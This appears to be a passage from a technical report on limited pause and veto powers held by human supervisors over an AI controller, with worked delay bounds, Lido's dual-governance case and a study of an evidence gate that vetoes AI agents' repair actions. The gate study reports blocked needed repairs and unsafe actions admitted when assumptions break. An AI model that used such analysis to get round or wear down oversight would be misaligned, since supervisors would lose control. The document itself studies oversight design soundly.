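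T ≤ (N + b(D + L))/(1 − (D + L)/P).

The formula gives a bound only if P, the time it takes to regain a pause, is greater than D + L, the length of a trial plus the length of a pause. For one-hour trials, the bound rises only from 153 to 170 hours. For a 20-hour trial with 10-hour pauses, regaining a pause must take more than 30 hours. Even if it takes 48 hours, a supervisor who starts with the maximum of three pauses can ruin six attempts in a row by pausing just before each one ends, and the seventh finishes after 200 hours.

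Short pauses can delay learning as much as long ones. A one-hour pause every 20 hours leaves the hall running 95% of the time, but no trial longer than 19 hours can finish without interruption. Several short interruptions did less harm to the simulated drone than a single long one, but they do more harm to a long trial. The jamming result doesn't help with long trials either, because each message fits into a single time step and can use any free step.

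The best remedy is usually to change the experiment, either by saving its state so that it can resume or by splitting it into shorter parts. If neither is possible, the rule can let a running trial finish before a pause takes effect. Schedulers do something similar with computer tasks, and *Response Time Upper Bounds for Fixed Priority Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Burns, 2008) gives response-time bounds that cover tasks with intervals in which an interruption has to wait. In the hall, however, this rule could delay a pause by up to 20 hours. That delay is tolerable when the supervisor only has doubts about the setting, provided that a separate emergency stop works immediately.

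### How many trials are enough

The fixed value used for N so far, 59, is an average. A good setting can clear after 35 trials, and each alarm adds about 20 more, so the delay depends partly on luck.

The next table shows the results of the two formulas for different numbers of trials, for ten-hour pauses and for single vetoes. In both cases the supervisor has a stock of three and regains one every 24 hours.

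| Trials completed | Chance that a good setting has cleared | Longest time with pauses | Longest time with vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 49% | 111 hours | 40 hours |
| 55 | 73% | 146 hours | 61 hours |
| 75 | 85% | 180 hours | 81 hours |
| 95 | 91% | 214 hours | 102 hours |
| 115 | 95% | 249 hours | 123 hours |

The times in each row are certain as long as everyone keeps to the rule, but the percentages depend on the chance pattern of alarms. A designer who wants a 95% chance of clearing a good setting should plan for 249 hours of pauses and trials, not 153. The designer should also set a maximum number of trials, because a bad setting will probably never clear and the hall would otherwise keep testing it.

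### Results that arrive late

The bounds also assume that the controller knows each result as soon as the trial ends. If an engineer has to check every result and takes up to 24 hours, the last result arrives at most 24 hours after the last trial, so the bound for 59 trials with ten-hour pauses rises from 153 to 177 hours. *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* (2026) describes the standard network calculus model of such a step, a server that holds every bit of data for at most a fixed time.

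Late results also reduce the controller's reward while it waits, because it has to keep making decisions without them. Researchers measure this loss as *regret*, the shortfall in reward compared with always making the best single choice. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds a fixed amount to regret if outcomes follow stable probabilities, but multiplies it if an opponent can choose the outcomes.

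Their method for the second case shows where the multiplication comes from. It runs several copies of an ordinary learning program and gives each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. If results take 24 rounds, it needs 25 copies, and each learns from only a twenty-fifth of the decisions. If the original program's regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the guaranteed limit on regret becomes five times as large.

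Alarms at a fixed rate belong to the first, milder case. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies this case for choices that share features, so the result of one choice also gives information about others. Its algorithm works in phases that each end when enough results have arrived. It can shorten a phase by running more trials than necessary and not waiting for the slowest results. If a phase needs N results and a share q of results arrives within a certain time, the phase takes roughly N/q rounds plus that time.

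For example, suppose half of the results from the server hall arrive within six hours and the rest take up to a week. Without vetoes, and ignoring the constants in the theorem, the controller could run 59 trials and wait a week for the last result, which takes 227 hours, or run 118 trials and wait six hours, which takes 124 hours.

This shortcut is safe only if the delay does not depend on the trial's result. Suppose a trial without an alarm counts immediately, but an alarm enters the log only after the engineer's 24-hour check. After 35 hourly trials, the log can contain alarms only from the first 11. A bad setting has a 31% chance of showing no alarms at that point, compared with 2.5% if alarms were logged immediately. The supervisor would approve many bad settings because their alarms had not yet been logged. The controller should count a trial as free of alarms only after the 24 hours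 have passed.

Schlisselberg and colleagues show that learning is also harder in theory when delays depend on results. If delays don't depend on results, the extra regret is proportional to the longest average delay, however many features the choices have. If they do, the extra regret also grows with the square root of the number of features, so with 50 features it is about seven times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms.

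### When the world changes during a pause

A pause creates a gap in the data, during which the learner gets no feedback. Joulani and colleagues describe work by Mesterharm on such gaps. If outcomes follow stable probabilities, regret increases by an amount that depends on the longest gap. If an opponent chooses the outcomes, the average gap multiplies the regret. A long pause therefore wastes time once when the probabilities are stable, but it continues to add to regret against an opponent, because what the learner knew before the gap may no longer be true.

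A server hall falls between a fixed environment and an adversarial one. Nobody chooses the alarms to confuse the controller, but new servers arrive, filters clog and the seasons change. Suppose each trial's result remains useful for estimating the alarm rate for 90 days. All 59 trials then have to fit into 90 days, so a finite delay bound isn't enough. The bound of 153 hours, or about six days, is well within that limit.

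The rule that returns a veto after every second informative proposal fails this test. At one proposal every 30 hours, the controller makes 72 in 90 days. Once the supervisor has used the initial stock of vetoes, half of the proposals go ahead, so the controller never has more than about 36 current results. The total number of trials keeps growing, and each further set of 59 still arrives by a known date, but the oldest results in the set have expired by the time the newest come in. For the controller to have 59 current results from 72 proposals, the supervisor could refuse at most 13 in any 90 days.

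### Several people with separate budgets

If k supervisors can each pause the hall under the same rule, the worst case is that they take turns. Both the stocks and the rates add up, and the bound becomes

T ≤ (N + kbD)/(1 − kD/P).

If each supervisor starts with three ten-hour pauses and gains one more every 24 hours, a single supervisor can delay the end of the 59 hours of trials until hour 153. Two can delay it until hour 714, which is about a month. Three can stop the trials permanently, since together they gain 30 hours of pauses every 24 hours. Three careful people who share the same doubt and work different shifts could do this without conspiring or even noticing.

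With single vetoes, the bound is less sensitive to the number of supervisors. If the controller proposes an informative trial every hour, two supervisors raise the bound only from 65 to 71 hours, and blocking every informative trial would take 24 supervisors. But if it proposes one only every 12 hours, two supervisors can block them all.

The delays from different powers add up in the same way. A supervisor with a stock of three pauses and three vetoes, who gains one more of each every 24 hours, can delay the trials for about 170 hours. If anyone also has an unlimited power, such as an emergency stop, the bound holds only as long as nobody uses it.

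If all the supervisors share a single budget of three pauses, the bound stays at 153 hours however many supervisors there are. But one supervisor can use up the pauses on minor doubts just before a colleague finds a serious one.

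## Veto rules in operation: a proved maximum delay, response times and blocked actions

The delay bounds for the server hall were calculated for an invented building, but at least one limited power of this kind, with a proved maximum delay, is in real use. Users of Lido, a financial service on the Ethereum blockchain, can use it to delay decisions made by people, not AI systems.

### How Lido's users can delay a decision

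Owners of ether, Ethereum's currency, can earn a reward by staking it, which means locking it up as security for the network. Lido stakes ether for its users and gives them a token, stETH, that represents the deposit. Holders of a different token, LDO, govern Lido by voting on changes to its software. A harmful change could cost stETH holders their deposits, although they have no vote. They could withdraw, but Ethereum limits how fast staked ether can leave, so a fixed notice period might end before they got out. Lido held $33 billion when Runtime Verification (2024), a company that checks software mathematically, described its review of the new rule.

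The rule, dual governance, took effect on July 4, 2025, according to Lido's *Dual Governance* overview. A stETH holder objects to a proposal by moving tokens into a holding account, where they must stay for at least five hours. If the objectors together hold enough stETH, every pending proposal must wait. Under the narrower definitions, this is a pause because it delays proposals without rejecting any. Only the governing body can cancel a proposal.

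The system is always in one of five states. The table uses the deployed software's settings, as listed in Lido's *Dual Governance* note on parameters.

| State | New proposals allowed? | Can proposals go ahead? | When the state ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes, three days after submission | When objections pass 1% of all stETH |
| Veto signalling | Yes | No | When a delay of 5 to 45 days runs out |
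| Deactivation | No | No | After three days, unless new objections restart signalling |
| Cooldown | No | Yes, if submitted before signalling began | After five hours |
| Rage quit | Yes | No | Once the objectors have withdrawn, and at least seven days later |

The delay during veto signalling grows with the share of stETH objecting. If that share is R percent, between 1 and 10, the delay in days is

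L(R) = 5 + 40 × (R − 1)/9.

Each extra percentage point therefore adds about 4.4 days. If more than 10% are still objecting after 45 days, a "rage quit" begins. Nothing can go ahead until the objectors have turned their tokens back into ether and left. The governing body is then free to act.

Public descriptions of the rule differ on the normal waiting time. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* gives it as four days instead of three. Both figures are correct, because the deployed software adds a day between scheduling a proposal and running it. Users can object only during the first three days. The fourth day gives an emergency committee time to react to a fault in the software.

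The second difference, which matters more, is when a rage quit starts. The summary in Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the proposal that introduced the rule, reads as if it starts as soon as objections cross 10%. According to the parameter note, objections must still be above 10% at the end of the 45 days. If the summary were literally true, one very large holder could end the limited part of the process on the first day.

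### The maximum delay

Runtime Verification proved an upper limit on the time between the start of veto signalling and the start of the cooldown:

delay ≤ L(R_max) + A + D + 2 seconds.

R_max is the largest share of stETH used to object at any point in that period, and L(R_max) is the delay for that share. A is five hours, the minimum time that signalling must last. D is three days, the longest that deactivation can last. Runtime Verification doesn't explain the 2 seconds. Ethereum's clock counts in whole seconds, so the extra 2 seconds probably cover two points where a time limit must be exceeded, not just reached.

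The limit holds because the delay is measured from when signalling first began. Suppose 2% object, which gives a delay of 9.4 days, and objections rise to 5% on the eleventh day, during deactivation. Signalling resumes, but it runs until 22.8 days after the original start, not for another 22.8 days. Late objectors can extend the delay only up to the value for the highest share reached. After that, the system takes at most five hours to leave signalling and three days to finish deactivation.

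| Highest share objecting | Delay, L | Longest time until the cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 1% | 5 days | 8.2 days |
| 2% | 9.4 days | 12.7 days |
| 5% | 22.8 days | 26.0 days |
| Just under 10% | 45 days | 48.2 days |

The proof requires that no rage quit begins and that every change of state happens as soon as the rules permit it. The second condition is not met automatically, because a program on a blockchain does nothing until somebody calls it.

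The limit applies to the state of the system, and a particular proposal can wait longer. If the governing body submits a proposal just after signalling has begun, it can't use the first cooldown, which is only for proposals submitted before signalling. If objections are still above 1% when that cooldown ends, signalling starts again, and the proposal must wait for the second cooldown. The wait can last two periods of 48.2 days with five hours between them, or nearly 97 days.

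### Why the cooldown matters

Without a cooldown, holders of just over 1% of stETH could start a new round of signalling as soon as the last one ended, and no proposal would ever go ahead. The rule has no veto budget, so they could object repeatedly with the same tokens, and the only drawback would be that they couldn't use those tokens in the meantime. Runtime Verification reported that stETH was worth $33 billion in total, so 1% was worth about $330 million. That is too much for most people, but not for a determined large holder.

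During the cooldown, pending proposals can go ahead even if opposition is still above 1%. Objectors who keep their tokens in the holding account can restart signalling five hours later, but this doesn't affect any proposal that the governing body schedules within those five hours. A proposal that isn't scheduled in that time waits for another round.

A cooldown is also risky because the governing body could submit a hostile proposal late in the process and push it through while nobody can object. Lido's rule prevents this by barring new proposals during deactivation and the cooldown, and by excluding from that cooldown anything submitted after signalling began. Any proposal that goes ahead has therefore been open to inspection for at least the three days of deactivation. A veto rule for the server hall could likewise reserve the cooldown for trials that the controller had proposed before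 the pause.

Runtime Verification's second proof shows that objectors are guaranteed a minimum delay. If they reach some share of stETH within three days of a proposal's submission and never fall below it, the proposal can't go ahead until the delay for that share has passed, counted from submission. If 2% object by the third day and stay, they have 9.4 days to persuade others, and each new objector extends the time. Users need this minimum, while the governing body needs the maximum delay set by the first proof, and a rule could easily provide one without the other.

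### Why a rage quit has no limit

Once a rage quit begins, the first proof no longer applies. The rage quit lasts until the objectors' last withdrawal request has gone through. This depends on Ethereum's queue and on how long people take to unwind their investments. Runtime Verification concluded that nobody can work out the duration from the state of dual governance alone. The seven days at the end are a minimum.

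A large holder could also trigger several rage quits in succession to stop the governing body from acting. Lido has two defences against this. After the first rage quit, objectors must wait 60 days before they can collect their ether, and each consecutive rage quit adds 15 days, up to a total of 180. If the system stays locked for a year, a tiebreaker committee may schedule proposals itself. This is a weaker guarantee than the 48.2 days because it depends on the committee's members agreeing to act.

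Two outside groups tested the parameter values before launch. CollectifDAO simulated the behaviour of individual holders and found that lowering the rage-quit threshold to 5% would make repeated rage quits much cheaper without helping genuine objectors much. The game-theory group 20squares warned that people might switch signalling on and off to delay decisions, and wanted the mechanism to be a last resort without "prolonged limbo states". But Lido's analysts accepted some limbo because it also gives the two sides time to negotiate.

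### What the checks covered

The two proofs came from a 2024 design review, in which Runtime Verification's engineers worked on a simplified model of the system. Their *Dual Governance Formal Verification Ethereum* (2025) applies symbolic execution to the compiled program. This technique runs a program with unknowns in place of numbers and follows every path it could take, so one test covers a whole range of inputs.

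All the tests passed. Among other things, they confirmed that proposals can't be scheduled during veto signalling, deactivation or a rage quit, and that new ones can't be submitted during deactivation or the cooldown. A proposal submitted after signalling began can't be scheduled during the cooldown, and a rage quit can't end before its seven-day extension has passed. To keep the calculations manageable, the engineers capped the sizes of amounts and dates and used simplified versions of the stETH token and the withdrawal queue.

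The findings above don't cover the emergency committee's power, which lies outside the veto rule. Any four of the committee's seven members can switch on an emergency mode that stops proposals from running automatically, and five can then disable dual governance. This power was due to expire in June 2026, and a proposal on Lido's forum would extend it by a year. The stated reasons for the extension are that even well-audited software turns out to have faults and that AI tools now find them faster. Researchers had recently reported weaknesses in Lido's own systems, partly thanks to such tools, though nobody had exploited them.

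### How fast people respond

A delay of weeks is acceptable when the decision can wait, but many blockchain services also face thefts that take minutes. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Oghenekaro and Talmon, 2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of them, somebody could in theory have used an emergency power, such as pausing a service or freezing an account. People used such a power in 130 of these cases, or 22%. Those 130 cases accounted for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion lost across the 601, so people mostly stepped in when a lot was at stake. Nobody intervened in the other 78%, which is close to the 80% that Perez found among incidents of AI harm.

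For 52 of the interventions, Oghenekaro and Talmon could verify who acted and how long it took.

| Who holds the power | Cases | Time to contain the incident | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people with keys | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38% |
| A delegated council | 9 | About 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote of the whole community | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The last column is misleading on its own. There are only five community votes, and slow groups look successful partly because in some of these cases a faster group had already contained the damage. In May 2025, for example, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The operators of the network's computers froze $162 million of it by refusing the thieves' transactions, and a community vote to recover the money came only after that.

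Narrow interventions, in which people froze particular accounts or functions, had a median containment success of 26%, compared with 10% for broad ones that stopped a whole service or network. The response was also slightly quicker with narrow interventions. An organisation that limits a supervisor to narrow stops may lose less protection than it expects, although the two kinds of stop probably dealt with different kinds of attack.

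### Rare, very large losses and tight budgets

Fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. Oghenekaro and Talmon describe the losses as following a power law with an exponent of about 1.33, which they take to mean a finite average but an infinite variance. Under this power law, a loss above $100 million is about 21 times rarer than one above $10 million. If losses followed an exponential distribution with an average of $10 million, the larger loss would be about 8,100 times rarer.

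The exact curve is doubtful. The paper supports it with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that gave a p-value below 0.001, but in that test a small p-value normally counts against the proposed curve. The data show losses concentrated in a few incidents, whichever curve fits best.

Because the losses are so concentrated, a veto budget does little harm where people can recognise the dangerous cases early, but much more where a catastrophe starts out looking like a routine fault. Suppose a team faces all 601 incidents and may stop only half of them. If it can't tell in advance which ones will be large, it should expect to miss about half of the avoidable losses. If it can, 50 stops would cover about 80% of those losses.

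Averages can also understate the harm when a veto budget runs out. If a supervisor has no vetoes left on one day in a hundred, and the year's one enormous loss falls on that day, the supervisor loses nearly all of the protection, even though vetoes were available 99% of the time. Most years contain no such loss, so a designer who sets the budget from a quiet year's records will tend to make it too small.

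Time limits on the power to pause carry the same risk. Balancer, a trading service, had built some of its pools so that nobody could pause them after a fixed date. When attackers exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused newer pools that had not reached their cutoff date and contained the loss there. It could no longer pause older pools, and the attack on those succeeded. Oghenekaro and Talmon recommend letting such powers expire only after the software has passed stated security tests, rather than on a fixed date.

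These figures support keeping the server hall's emergency stop outside any budget or cooldown. A five-hour cooldown that disabled every stop would last ten times as long as the key holders' median response time. The figures are less informative about vetoes based on uncertainty, because the data, like Perez's, contain only cases where something went wrong.

### An evidence gate for AI agents

He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, tested software that vetoes the actions of AI agents that repair computer infrastructure. They counted both the harmful actions it allowed and the safe actions it blocked. In a typical case, a database runs on three machines, and the main one stops answering. If it has crashed, an agent should promote a copy to take its place. If it is still running but cut off by a network fault, promoting a copy leaves two machines accepting conflicting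 changes.

The gate described by He and Yu requires three things. Enough physically separate sources, such as a database query, a management connection and a separate record of which machine is in charge, must confirm the reason for the action. The action must be safe under every explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Any condition that could have changed must still hold when the action runs. The gate doesn't count how many AI models agree, because models that share training data and read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes. If the evidence is ambiguous, the gate can run a probe that reads information without changing anything, or pass the case to a human.

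The first version deadlocked. In 40 test cases it allowed no unsafe actions, but it also blocked all 19 needed repairs. It ran none of the 549 probes the agents requested. It also discarded 95 valid arguments because the prototype tied them to the agents' votes on the final action, so an agent that voted for caution also lost its evidence.

The results changed after He and Yu separated arguments from votes and let the gate run probes. The table covers cases where the gate's assumptions held.

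| Test | Unsafe actions admitted | Needed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 40 cases | 0 of 40 | 19 of 19 |
| 36 new cases, scripted agents, no probes | 0 of 31 | 4 of 9 |
| The same cases with probes | 0 of 31 | 0 of 9 |
| The same cases, AI models, 15 runs | 0 of 465 | 2 of 135 |
| 12 further cases, one AI model, 20 runs | 0 of 220 | 20 of 80 |

An early run with probes allowed one unsafe action. The system had changed between two readings, and the gate combined them as if they were taken at the same moment. He and Yu then added a check for this.

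The 20 blocked repairs in the last row came from only two cases, in which the model had left out part of an argument that the gate would have accepted. When ordinary software filled in the missing steps, the gate allowed all 80 repairs and still admitted nothing unsafe in these cases. But in a control case with a deliberately faulty safety rule, the gate admitted the unsafe action in all 20 runs with the extra software and in none of 20 without it, when the model had hesitated to use the rule. Some of the earlier safety had therefore come from the model's hesitation, which nobody had designed. He and Yu leave the extra software switched off by default.

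The gate is also only as reliable as its operators' description of the world. In five of the 36 new cases, He and Yu deliberately broke an assumption, for example by recording two sensors as independent when they weren't. Across 75 runs of these cases, the gate admitted 47 unsafe actions.

The zeros also warrant some caution. He and Yu work for OpenKedge, the company behind the software, and they wrote and labelled the cases themselves. The 465 runs repeat 31 cases, and repeating a case gives little evidence about new ones. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample of real incidents, a gate that failed on 9% of incidents would have about a one in 20 chance of passing all 31.

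The stronger finding is that the probes cut wrongly blocked repairs from four in nine to none, with the same cases, the same gate and no loosening of the safety standard. The gate had refused those repairs for lack of evidence that a harmless probe could supply. In the server hall, the gate would find no such probe and would pass the case back to the supervisor.

### What waiting costs

The same difference limits how far Lido's rule can serve as a model for AI systems. A proposal to Lido's governing body is a published piece of software, so the body can find out what it contains without running it. The text is the same after 48 days in the queue, and anyone can study it during that time. An auditor may even find a flaw. Delay does harm when a change is urgent, so Lido tries to keep urgent matters out of the main voting process.

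A controller that needs the warmer setting to learn the alarm rate learns nothing about that rate during 48 days of vetoes. The cost model in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* omits this kind of loss because it treats the disruption from a pause as a single shock that doesn't grow with the pause's length. That may be reasonable for a trading service during an attack, but not for a system that loses data with every hour of a pause.

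The disputes also end differently. Lido's objectors fear for their deposits, and a rage quit lets them withdraw them before the change takes effect. This removes their reason for objecting, even if nobody has changed their mind about the proposal. The supervisor of the server hall can't remove the servers before each trial, so the reason for the veto remains as long as the uncertainty does.

Lido's limits would therefore protect learning poorly if a designer copied them unchanged. A proposal needs only one opening, which a five-hour cooldown provides, but the controller needs about 59 one-hour trials. If the supervisor always used the longest delay short of a rage quit, the controller would get five trials every 48 days and finish the fifty-ninth after about 581 days, or 19 months. With a 60-hour cooldown, all 59 trials would fit into the first opening and finish within 51 days. The supervisor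 could not use uncertainty vetoes for those two and a half days, but the emergency stop would still work.
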